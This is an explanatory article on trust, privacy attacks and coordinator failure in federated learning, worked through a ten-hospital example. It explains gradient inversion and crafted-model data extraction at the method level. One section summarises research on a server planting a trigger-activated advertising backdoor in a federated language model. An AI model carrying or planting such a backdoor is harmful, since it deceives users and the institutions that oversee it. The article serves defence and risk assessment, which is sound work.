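# Single Points of Failure and Trust Between Nodes in Federated Learning

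## How federated learning works and who must trust whom

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central party. The central party merges the changes, returns the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Google uses the method to train next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and hospitals and banks have adopted it where privacy law or competition keeps them from exchanging records.

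The devices and organisations that hold the data are the participants, also called clients or nodes. Every exchange passes through a coordinator, or server, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a potential single point of failure, meaning a component whose loss stops the whole system. Participants must also trust the coordinator, because they cannot see most of what it does. They must trust one another too, because they cannot see each other's data and a bad contribution from any of them ends up in the model they all use.

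### One round of federated averaging

A model here is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model makes few errors on known examples, as measured by a score called the loss. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction opposite to the gradient, which makes the model slightly better each time. A participant in federated learning usually sends the sum of its shifts, called its update, which equals its parameters after local training minus its parameters before.

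The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each cycle, called a round, runs as follows.

1. The coordinator picks participants from those available.
2. It sends each of them the current model and a program for training it.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own records.
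4. The participants send back their updates, and the coordinator takes a weighted mean.
5. The coordinator adds the mean to the current model, which becomes the starting point of the next round.

In symbols:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $u_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant trained on, and $n$ is the total number of records across all participants in the round.

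For example, three participants with 100, 300 and 600 records might send updates of 1, 2 and 4 for a single parameter. The mean weighted by record count is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.1, so a parameter that was 10 before the round becomes 13.1. An unweighted mean would be 2.33. The participants report their own record counts, and the coordinator cannot count the records itself because it never sees them. If the smallest participant claimed 900 records instead of 100, the weighted mean would fall from 3.1 to about 2.17, even with the same updates.

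Participants do most of the computation between messages. A participant that goes through its $n_k$ records $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ training steps per round, so 600 records, five passes and batches of ten make 300 steps. McMahan and colleagues found that this extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with combining gradients after every step. After 300 steps, the update combines 300 gradients, each computed at slightly different model parameters. Sending models, updates or gradients is therefore equivalent only when each participant takes one step, though *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equivalent.

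Averaging models can also produce a worse one. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when they started from different random parameters, but better than both on the full training set when they started from the same ones. Step 2 therefore has to give everyone the same model, and the basic procedure gives participants no way to check that it did.

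Updates can also reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user typed. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in a briefing on federated learning (EDPS, 2025) against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished model is anonymous.

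### Phones and hospitals

Trust in federated learning depends a good deal on whether the federation is cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device federations join phones or similar devices, potentially billions of them. Cross-silo federations join organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them according to Avent and colleagues.

In cross-device federated learning, any one phone will probably take part in a training task only once, and the coordinator has no identifier for contacting it again. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which keeps phones anonymous by design. The system uses Android's attestation service, a signed check that the device and the app are genuine, which helps protect against modified apps. It does not stop someone who owns many genuine phones, a problem the paper mentions but leaves open. One party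 posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack, and anonymity makes it hard to rule out.

Phones also drop out. They train only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, and Bonawitz and colleagues saw 6 to 10% drop out of a typical round. Their coordinator therefore invited 130% of the number it needed. For a target of 300 that means 390 invitations; if a tenth drop out, 351 remain, and the coordinator can ignore the slowest. Losses are far larger over a whole training run. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, examined a Japanese keyboard model that Google had trained the old way over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The selection favoured phones that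 were available often or at unpopular hours.

Hospitals, unlike phones, are identifiable and can be held legally accountable. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with cross-silo experience for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. All of them said their projects ran within established relationships under legal contracts. Contracts don't prevent attacks, but they give the other members a way to retaliate, and that was enough for them to go ahead. Every deployment also had one trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium. One interviewee recalled outside partners who wanted to talk only to the leader, not to each other. Hospitals drop out less often than phones, but losing one does more harm because it may hold most of the cases of a rare disease, whereas a phone is one of hundreds in a round.

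Suppose ten hospitals want a shared diagnostic model because none sees enough patients to train a good one alone. Each has 1,000 labelled scans, so each hospital's update has a weight of one tenth. If one hospital loses its connection, the other nine updates each have a weight of one ninth. The hospitals hire a company to operate the coordinator, which runs on rented cloud servers.

### The coordinator's jobs

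That company has at least seven jobs, and a hospital could reasonably trust it with some and not with others.

The coordinator chooses who takes part in each round. In Google's 2019 design, it waits until enough phones have checked in or a time limit runs out, then samples from them, or abandons the round if too few checked in. Participants have to trust the coordinator to choose fairly. Before it can choose, someone has to admit members and issue the identities and cryptographic keys they use to recognise one another's messages. A party that issues keys can also create fake members. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google say that an independent key system would ideally issue the keys.

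The coordinator then sends every participant the model and the program to run on its private data. When the updates come back, the coordinator combines them, so participants must trust it both to do this correctly and to keep their individual updates private. Google's 2019 system held updates in memory and wrote nothing to disk until it had merged them, so there was no log of individual updates for an intruder to steal. Phone owners had to trust Google on this because they could not verify what ran on its servers.

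Between rounds, the server saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model used to resume training after a failure. Whoever stores them can lose them, alter them or secretly go back to an old one.

Someone must also write and distribute the software. Google's server accepted a training plan only if it came from auditable, peer-reviewed code, passed its tests in simulation, stayed within resource limits and worked on every version of the machine-learning software it was meant to support. Google ran these checks on its own engineers' work, but ten hospitals training a model together would first have to agree on who does the checking.

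The last step is to release the model. In the usual workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers decide when to stop training, test the candidate models, and roll out the chosen one in stages so that they can withdraw it if it performs badly. When organisations train a model together, their contract must also specify who gets a copy and what they may do with it.

Large systems spread these jobs over many machines, and papers about them often use "Coordinator" for one program among several. *Papaya* (2021) describes Meta's system, which adds machines for accepting connections from phones and combining updates as demand grows, but has only one Coordinator to hand out the work. *Totoro+* (2026) reports the same single-master pattern in the frameworks of Google, Apple, IBM and LinkedIn. Google's own account, however, describes many Coordinator programs, one for each population of devices,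 and says the system starts a replacement if one dies. This handles machine failures, but trust depends on who runs the machines, and one company still runs them all.

The hospitals' arrangement involves more parties than the ten of them and the company:

| Who relies | On whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | The company running the coordinator | The same model for everyone, correct sums, no reading of single updates, fair selection |
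| Each hospital | The other nine | Honest record counts, sound updates, no attempt to extract patient data from the shared model |
| The company | The hospitals | Turning up for rounds and running the agreed program |
| Hospitals and company | The cloud provider | Working servers, and staff who keep out of their memory |
| Hospitals and company | The software's authors | A program that does what its description promises |
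| Patients | Their own hospital, and through it everyone above | Confidentiality and a model that is safe to use |

### Crashed, curious and malicious parties

Any party in that table can fail the others, and security researchers have standard names for the types of failure. The simplest is a crash fault, in which a party stops responding. The other parties can't tell a crashed party from a slow one, so they set a time limit and continue without any party that misses it.

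An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from whatever it receives. Daly and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can store and study all the data that reaches a server but cannot change the code running there. A malicious party departs from the protocol on purpose. A Byzantine fault can involve any behaviour, including telling different parties different things, and need not be deliberate. For example, a hospital's export script might mix up the labels on its scans.

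Participants can be curious, just as the coordinator can. In the earlier example of three participants with a weighted mean of 3.1, the participant with 600 records knows that it contributed 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the other two must have contributed 0.7 between them. If there were only one other participant, the participant with 600 records could calculate the other's update exactly, provided it knew the record counts.

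A defence against one party or one behaviour may not protect against another. Avent and colleagues give the example of a system that offers strong privacy against a malicious analyst, who sees only trained models, but none against a malicious server. A hospital therefore learns little from a claim that a federation is "secure" unless the claim specifies the party and the behaviour it covers.

### Differential privacy

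The subtraction above works even if nobody ever sees a single update, because the information sits in the result. Differential privacy deals with this leak. Loosely, a computation is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data barely changes how likely each possible result is. The exact condition on a randomised computation $M$ is that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

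$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Federated learning systems usually meet the condition by capping the size of each contribution, so that nobody can move the result far, and then adding random noise in proportion to the cap. The noise reduces accuracy.

The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$. According to Daly and colleagues' 2024 paper, Google launched more than thirty Gboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. One person's data can make a given result at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at the low end of that range and 880,000 times at the high end. The high-end guarantee is weak, although it describes the worst case and real leakage may be far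 smaller.

The protection also depends on whose data the noise hides and who adds it. Noise that hides one patient among a hospital's 1,000 will not hide the hospital. In those Gboard models, the server added the noise, so the guarantee held only if the server did so honestly. Participants can instead each add a little noise themselves. Google tried this for a text-selection model, but the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

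### A definition that moved

Early definitions of federated learning focused on where the data is kept. McMahan and colleagues described a local dataset that is "never uploaded to the server", but acknowledged that some trust in the server was still needed. In 2019, Avent and colleagues extended the idea from phones to organisations. In their definition, too, raw data stays where it is and participants send only focused updates for immediate aggregation.

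The 2024 definition by Daly and colleagues no longer refers to the data's location. Under it, a complete system should give participants full control over their data, which computations may use it, and how far those computations anonymise their outputs. Daly and colleagues also list verifiability, ideally by both users and outside auditors, among their principles, but acknowledge that practice lagged behind. Their progress table marks verifiability in 2021–2024 as "same as" 2017–2020.

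Google's 2026 paper, by Daly and colleagues, repeats the 2024 definition word for word and then describes a system that the 2019 wording would have excluded. In this system, phones upload the training data itself, in encrypted form. Only servers with a trusted execution environment can decrypt it, and only for programs on a public list. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. In 2019, Avent and colleagues, many of them at Google, called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly dispreferred" to sending updates, because a breach of the hardware would expose more. That objection still stands, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. But outsiders can now check what the servers do with the data.

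This affects how the ten hospitals word their contracts. The EDPS's 2025 briefing still describes federated learning as each source processing its raw data locally. A hospital lawyer who reads the term that way could sign a contract that lets the scans leave the hospital, and the supplier would have used the term correctly under Google's definition.

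## Listing what a failed, curious or hostile coordinator can do

The company that runs the coordinator for the ten hospitals has seven jobs. When one of them goes wrong, the coordinator stops, reads data it should not see, alters the model, or excludes a member. A hospital can use these four outcomes to assess a coordinator before signing a contract.

1. List everyone who could control the coordinator. Here that means the company, each employee with access, the cloud provider, and anyone who breaks in.
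2. Under each heading, note what these people could do while following the protocol, and then what they could do by breaking it.
3. Work out how a hospital would find out, and how soon.
4. Decide whether the hospitals could undo the damage.

The fourth step should set the priorities. Hospitals can restart a stalled training run, but they cannot take back a patient's record once someone has copied it. The ten hospitals might fill in the assessment like this:

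| Heading | What could happen | How the hospitals would find out | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops | The servers crash, or the company closes or withdraws the service | At once, because no model arrives | Yes, if someone kept a recent copy of the model |
| It reads | Someone at the company reconstructs patient records from one hospital's update | Probably never if the coordinator follows the protocol; perhaps, by inspecting the model, if it does not | No |
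| It alters | The released model has hidden behaviour, or gives one hospital too much weight | Ordinary accuracy tests may miss it | They can retrain, but patients may already have come to harm |
| It excludes | One hospital's updates never count, or it never gets the final model | The hospital may see only a message that it missed a deadline | Partly, by repeating the rounds |

### It stops

A coordinator that stops working exposes no patient data, but it delays training. How long depends on whether a copy of the model survives. If the company's servers fail permanently in round 80 of 100 and the hospitals have kept the model they receive each round, they lose one round of work. If nobody kept a copy and the checkpoints were on the same servers, they lose all 80.

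The company may also hold things that no hospital has, such as the membership list, the cryptographic keys and the training settings. The hospitals should write down who else has a copy of each. They should also plan for the company going bankrupt or switching off the service in a dispute over fees.

### It reads: how an update gives data away

Neural networks consist of layers of small units called neurons. In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by its weights $w$, adds a number $b$ called the bias, and passes on the result, $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the loss rises as $z$ rises. Raising a weight slightly raises $z$ in proportion to the matching input, while raising the bias raises $z$ directly. The gradients are therefore

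$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

The coordinator can recover the private record $x$ by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. For a patient whose record is (2, 5) and a factor $\delta$ of 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, so the division gives (2, 5). If the hospital took a single training step, its update is these gradients times a constant, which cancels in the division.

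Hospitals normally train on batches of records, and averaging the gradients over a batch mixes the records together. Suppose the batch also contains a patient with record (4, 1) and a factor of 0.1. The average weight gradient is then (0.5, 0.8) and the average bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives (2.5, 4), a weighted average of the two records with three quarters of the weight on the first patient. If the second patient's factor is negative, say −0.1, the division gives (1, 7), which does not lie between the two records.

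Two other things make the images harder to recover. First, the linear layers in image networks usually come near the end. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the division then returns the network's internal summary of the image, which the attacker still has to turn back into pixels. Second, with local training, a hospital that goes through its 1,000 scans five times in batches of ten sends only the combined change from 500 training steps.

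The blur can fail when neurons use ReLU, a common rule that passes on positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron that outputs zero for a record gets no gradient from it. If a neuron outputs a positive value for only one record in a batch, the division returns that record exactly, whatever the batch size.

### A coordinator that follows the protocol

Researchers call the recovery of training data from an update gradient inversion. An honest-but-curious coordinator has to work with the updates as they arrive, and for images the usual method is to guess and check:

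$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(g(x),\, g^*\big)$$

Here $g^*$ is the gradient the hospital sent, $g(x)$ is the gradient the same model produces on a guessed image $x$, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave this attacker nearly every advantage. The participant trained on one image for one step, and the attacker already knew the image's label. Of the five modern image classifiers they tested at the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, mostly coarse shapes and colours. With two images in the batch, the reconstruction was just noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained in the usual way. Valadi and colleagues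 conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable in modern vision systems, even with a batch of one.

They trace much of the resistance to normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. During training, many networks compute the scale from the current input, which makes it harder to work backwards from the gradient. When participants used a fixed scale instead, two models that had resisted became vulnerable. The order of operations also mattered. Two versions of ResNet-18 differed only in whether normalisation came before or after a certain operation, and only one of them leaked.

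An attack could fail simply because the search was poor. To check, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from noise towards the true image and tested whether the attacker's score favoured that direction over ten random ones. For the three detectors in normal training, one of the random directions scored better than the true one 88 to 97% of the time. A search that starts from noise would therefore have nothing to guide it towards the true image. The check was less useful on the large image classifiers, where it failed to separate the vulnerable model from the resistant ones.

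Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting and did not test attackers who use a separate model of what the images should look like. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the configurations that leaked. A hospital should therefore ask for a test on its own model rather than rely on results for large general-purpose models.

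Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared several families of attack and also found that larger batches and several local training steps help to resist guess-and-check. They derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large doubles the limit. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped search problem, which is rare in real networks, so the limit is only a guide.

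The reassuring findings are mostly about images. Sweden's privacy regulator raised gradient inversion in its review of a hospital pilot whose model used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions carry over to such data. *TIGER* (2026) describes an honest-but-curious attack that recovers text from transformers, the type of network behind language models. For fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, the earlier attacks SPEAR and SPEAR++ recover exact records from batches of up to 200. They work only if the batch is smaller than the number of values in each record, so a table with 18 columns escapes them at batch sizes of 18 or more. A scan has thousands of pixels, so a batch would need thousands of scans to escape this way.

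A coordinator can also weaken participants' privacy through its choice of model design, without breaking any rule. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server follows the protocol but adds trainable positional embeddings, numbers that encode where each patch of an image sits, to the architecture it chooses. These make the participants' images easier to recover and do not hurt accuracy, so participants have no obvious reason to object. If the company picks the architecture for the ten hospitals, its promise to follow the protocol gives them little protection against this. The hospitals should choose the design themselves or have someone independent review it.

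### A coordinator that crafts the model

A malicious coordinator sends out the model, so it can set the weights to make each neuron respond to the records it wants to separate from the others mixed into a client's update.

For the two patients above, the coordinator gives two neurons different biases but the same weights, (1, 0), so that each uses only the first number in a record. With a bias of −3, neuron A responds only to the patient with record (4, 1). With a bias of −1, neuron B responds to both patients. Leaving out the averaging, which cancels, neuron A has a weight gradient of (0.4, 0.1) and a bias gradient of 0.1, while neuron B has (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4. Subtracting A's gradients from B's leaves (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, and dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives (2, 5), the other patient's record. The coordinator also has to set the later layers so that each patient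 has the same factor at both neurons, which it can do because it controls those weights too.

*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) turns this idea into a search. The coordinator does not know in advance where the records lie, so it uses many neurons to cut the data into slices, discards the empty ones and cuts the rest more finely in the next round. The method recovered up to 1,024 images from a single batch in ten rounds. It could not tell a slice with one record from a slice with two very similar ones, so some of the reconstructed records were mixtures. This is a particular problem for tables, because a person cannot spot an error in a row of numbers the way they often can in a photo.

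*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes that weakness. The coordinator randomly changes the last layer between rounds, which changes the factor that scales each record's gradient. If a slice holds only one record, its gradient just grows or shrinks, but if it holds two, the proportions of the mixture also change. The coordinator can therefore compare the slices before and after to certify that it has separated the records.

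In a test on census records, where a participant trained a fully connected network on 2,048 people at once, the attack recovered all 2,048 records exactly in 11 rounds and certified them one round later. The earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with its main setting tuned in its favour, and after four rounds it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records along with about 430 false ones. The attacker needed to know only the range of values each column could take, and didn't need a sample of similar data.

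Those figures come from participants who sent the gradient of a single step. Local training weakens the attack without stopping it. Diana and colleagues repeated it on 1,024 records, with 30 rounds and several local steps per round:

| Local training in each round | Training steps | Records recovered correctly, of 1,024 | False records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One pass, batches of 512 | 2 | 804 | 182 |
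| One pass, batches of 128 | 8 | 560 | 18 |
| Five passes, batches of 512 | 10 | 547 | 138 |
| Five passes, batches of 128 | 40 | 259 | 27 |

The ten hospitals' 500 steps are far outside this range, and Diana and colleagues used a very small step size, so their model changed little between steps. Recovery would probably be lower for the hospitals. But the coordinator usually distributes the training settings, and a malicious one could ask for a single step on all the data. Hospitals that rely on local training for protection should fix those settings in the contract and set their own software to reject any others.

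The attack also has limits that hold under every setting. Diana and colleagues demonstrated it on fully connected networks, which are common for tabular data, and left more complex architectures to future work. *ARES* (2026) describes a malicious attack that does cover image networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The server changes only the weights and biases, because participants would notice a change to the agreed architecture. This attack assumes that the data have a compact representation, as most images do.

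### Whether the hospitals would notice

Researchers disagree about how much crafted-model attacks matter, mainly because they disagree about whether participants would detect them. Guo and colleagues call the attacks effective but impractical because participants can easily spot them, and Valadi and colleagues set them aside partly for that reason. Diana and colleagues instead assume that participants trust the server and train on whatever it sends.

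Carletti and colleagues tested four attacks that their designers had presented as hard to detect. They developed checks that a participant can run on its own computer, using the model it has just received and the one it last trained.

- The weight check looks for patterns that normal training almost never produces, such as neurons that are copies of one another or biases in evenly spaced order.
- The loss check runs both models on the participant's own data and looks for a sudden jump in errors.
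- The gradient check looks for a collapse in the size of the gradients, which one of the four attacks causes.

In simulations with 10 and 100 participants, the checks caught every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and model. False alarms were rare in most combinations, but in one setup with 10 participants the checks flagged 34% of honest rounds. Stricter thresholds for raising an alarm cut that to about 4% and still caught nearly every attack.

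If each of ten hospitals has a 4.1% false-alarm rate per round and the false alarms are independent, at least one hospital will stop in about a third of all rounds (1 − 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). If each hospital's rate were 34%, almost every round would have a false alarm. The hospitals would need a rule for what happens after an alarm, or staff would soon learn to ignore it. The published procedure has the participant stop training and notify the server, which doesn't help if the server's operator is the attacker, so a hospital should tell the other nine.

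Carletti and colleagues did not test either slicing attack. The weight check would probably catch the published versions, because both give many first-layer neurons identical weights, which the check measures. An attacker could respond by crafting only some of the neurons and taking more rounds. The loss check would be harder to fool, since a model full of crafted weights is unlikely to diagnose scans well. How well the checks would work against an attacker who knows about them is still an open question.

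The hospitals can also run a less demanding check. Each computes a short fingerprint of the model it received, and they compare fingerprints without going through the company. This exposes a coordinator that sends a crafted model to only one or two victims, as in Carletti and colleagues' simulations. It also exposes the model inconsistency attack, in which the coordinator sends out different models to get around secure aggregation. It does not detect a coordinator that sends the same crafted model to everyone.

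### It alters

The coordinator computes the average of the hospitals' updates, and no hospital can check it because none of them sees the other updates. Suppose nine hospitals send an update of 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends 3. With equal weights, the average is 1.2. If the coordinator secretly gives the tenth hospital half the total weight, the average is 2.0, and the hospitals see only a new model that looks like any other.

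A more serious change is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Dishonest participants can plant backdoors through their updates, but the coordinator can do so more directly by editing the finished model. But the coordinator has no patient data to train on, and editing the model with the wrong data makes it noticeably worse.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, measured this difficulty and then found a way around it. In their scenario, several institutions fine-tune a language model to answer medical, legal or mental health questions, and the company that runs the server secretly works with an advertiser. When a user's question includes a phrase such as a request to suggest a clinic, the company wants the model to answer the question and also recommend the advertiser's clinic. Otherwise, it wants the model to behave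 normally.

They first edited a medical model with three sources of data, using four participants and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The server trained the final model on 200 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger. Another language model graded the answers out of ten.

| Data used to plant the backdoor | Trigger worked | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
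| Questions and answers written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Only the participants' own data produced a backdoor that worked and left ordinary answers nearly as good as before. The server is not supposed to have that data, so Zhu and colleagues approximated it from the participants' updates. The server works out which words appeared in a participant's batch, uses an outside language model to assemble them into plausible questions and answers, and adds the trigger and the advertisement to some of these examples. It edits the model once, just before release, because honest updates in later rounds would gradually remove the backdoor.

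With the reconstructed data, the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time and ordinary answers barely changed. The server needed to reconstruct only 5 to 20% of the gradients. The attack also worked when participants trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power. Gradient inversion is usually discussed as a privacy problem, but here even a rough reconstruction was enough to compromise the model.

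Hiding individual updates from the server would therefore remove its best source of data, but the server could still edit the model. In the table, a server without any updates used text from a language model to plant a backdoor that worked 93% of the time. The model's score on ordinary questions fell from 7.69 to 4.67, which the institutions could notice by comparing the released model with the one from the previous round. A well-disguised backdoor would pass that test, because the testers do not know the trigger.

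Zhu and colleagues call their server malicious but compliant with the protocol, since it sends out models and averages updates as agreed. The hospitals' contract should rule out that reading by forbidding any change to the model between the last average and release. Otherwise, the company could argue that the extra training was routine processing. In a diagnostic model, the equivalent backdoor might make the model report a healthy patient when a scan contains a small mark.

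### It excludes

The coordinator decides whose updates count, and an excluded hospital has trouble proving that the exclusion was deliberate. The coordinator can say that the update came late or the connection dropped, and both happen often enough to be believable. The damage depends on the hospital's data. If the ten hospitals have 60 scans of a rare disease between them and one hospital has 45, leaving it out removes three quarters of the cases the model could learn from. Overall accuracy may hardly change, because those 45 scans are less than half a percent of the total 10,000.

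A member that runs the coordinator has the clearest motive to exclude or delay a rival, because it might benefit if the rival's patients were poorly represented or if the rival got the final model late. Outside companies have fewer reasons to exclude a hospital, though a fee dispute is one.

A coordinator can also exclude members to help it carry out the reading attacks. If it drops nine of the ten hospitals from a round, the "average" is the remaining hospital's update. The hospitals should set a minimum number of participants per round. Each hospital should also record when it sends each update and compare that record with the coordinator's list of the updates it counted. A mismatch does not show who is at fault, but it gives the hospital something specific to raise.

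### When someone else takes over the coordinator

An honest company can still lose control of its servers. *ARES* notes that anyone who gets hold of the server's state, even through a temporary breach, could carry out the attack it describes. An intruder who controls the coordinator can do everything listed under the four headings.

An attacker can get in through the federated learning software itself. In April 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-24186, in how FLARE, its software kit for building federations, deserialises incoming messages. Deserialising means rebuilding data from the bytes a program receives. If a program does this without enough checks, a malicious message can make it run the sender's code. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, or high severity. Version 2.7.2 fixes the flaw, which affects all earlier versions.

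The attacker needs only a basic account, which every member of a federation has. A single compromised hospital could therefore attack a machine that accepts its messages. The obvious target is the coordinator, which exchanges messages with every hospital, so an intruder there would be well placed to attack the other nine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 29 April 2026, but that was only a day after publication.

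On the same day, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24178, a flaw in FLARE's dashboard, the web page for managing users. It scored 9.8 (critical) because an attacker needed no account. NVIDIA lists data tampering, information disclosure and denial of service among the possible results. Version 2.7.2 also fixes this flaw.

Both types of problem had occurred in FLARE before. In 2022 it had at least three deserialisation flaws, each scored 9.8 and exploitable without an account. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) concerned the component that handles the certificates members use to recognise one another, and NVD's *CVE-2022-31605* concerned the reading of configuration files. Both affected versions before 2.1.2. Another, OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), lasted until version 2.1.4. The 2026 deserialisation flaw requires an account, but this offers little protection when the accounts belong to ten separate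 organisations with different security standards.

A product whose maker looks for flaws and publishes them will have more on record, so these records do not show that FLARE is worse than other frameworks. They do show that the hospitals have to maintain the software as a group. All eleven installations, the company's and the hospitals' own, need version 2.7.2 or later, and the contract should specify who can demand an upgrade and how quickly it must be done. Each hospital should also run the federated learning program on a machine that can reach the training scans and little else, so that an intruder who gets in through the federation does not reach the hospital's other patient records.

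## Keeping training running when the coordinator fails

How much work the ten hospitals must repeat after a coordinator crash depends partly on the moment it happens. Suppose the company's server stops during round 41:

| Moment of the crash | What is lost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model goes out | Only time | The hospitals wait |
| While the hospitals train | Nothing, if each hospital keeps its update until a coordinator confirms receipt | They finish training and send the update later |
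| While updates arrive | Updates that existed only in the server's memory | The hospitals send them again |
| After the merge, before the save | The new model | The replacement merges the updates again |
| While the new model goes out | No training, but some hospitals have the new model and others the old one | The replacement sends everyone the new model |

Until recently, few systems prepared for a coordinator failure. According to *Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks* (2023), most earlier studies of crashes in federated learning looked at the participants' devices and assumed that the server never failed. In *Flotilla*, Banerjee, Modi and colleagues (2025) compared six other frameworks, including Flower, OpenFL and FedML, none of which could restart a failed server unless the user programmed the restart.

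### What to save

A replacement coordinator needs five things:

- The current model.
- The round number, so that it can reject updates that belong to an earlier round.
- The optimiser state. Many coordinators don't simply add the average update to the model. They also keep a running average of past changes, called momentum, and training can stumble if it disappears.
- The privacy budget spent so far, for federations that use differential privacy.
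- The membership list, with the keys that identify each hospital.

A crash can make the coordinator undercount how much of the privacy budget it has used. Suppose it releases the model from round 41, crashes before saving it, restarts from round 40 and runs round 41 again. It has now released two results computed from the same patients. Under the simplest accounting rule, two releases with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 each add up to 0.2, but the saved record shows only one of them. The coordinator should therefore record the privacy loss before releasing the model. If it crashes in between, the record overstates the loss, which does patients no harm.

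Repeating a round can also expose a single hospital's update. In the earlier example, nine hospitals send updates of 1 and the tenth sends 3, so the average is 1.2. Suppose the coordinator releases that result and crashes, and its replacement repeats the round while the tenth hospital is offline. The other nine send the same updates again, and the average is 1.0. Anyone who has both results can calculate the tenth hospital's update as 10 × 1.2 − 9 × 1.0 = 3. So once any hospital has received the result of a round, the replacement should fetch that model from the hospital instead of running the round again.

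A checkpoint's contents also affect privacy. When Banerjee and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, on 12 devices, each checkpoint took up 560 MiB, of which 43 MiB was the shared model and 517 MiB was the devices' individual models. A thief with that file could try the reconstruction attacks on every participant. Google's 2019 system, described by Bonawitz and colleagues, kept individual updates only in memory, so a round had to start again if the machine merging it crashed. The hospitals should do the same, because they would lose only time by repeating a round.

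### Restarting, or keeping a standby ready

The protection with the least overhead is to save a checkpoint regularly and restart the coordinator on any working machine. With a checkpoint every $k$ rounds, a crash loses at most $k$ rounds of training. In Flotilla's tests, which by default saved every fifth round, each checkpoint took between 0.14 and 9.3 seconds, and checkpointing took at most 0.32% of the running time. Saving after every round would therefore have taken at most about 1.6%.

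A warm standby is a second server that is already running and can pick up the current state. Flotilla supports this by writing every change of state to an external database, which added 1.6 seconds to a 47-minute run. Banerjee and colleagues trained a small image network on a cluster of Raspberry Pi computers, killed the server after every five rounds, and had an identical machine take over. The new server needed about 0.75 seconds to start and 0.075 seconds to load the state. Finishing the interrupted round took 171 seconds, against 178 for a normal round, so nearly all the recovery time was spent repeating training. Accuracy was similar to that of an uninterrupted run.

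Those figures leave out the time it takes to notice a crash. Flotilla treats a participant as inactive after five missed signals, five seconds apart, so a standby that applied the same rule to the server would wait 25 seconds before treating it as failed. The database and the message service that connects the machines must also survive the crash. A server can crash while writing its state, so Flotilla leaves the restarted code to check whether the saved state is complete.

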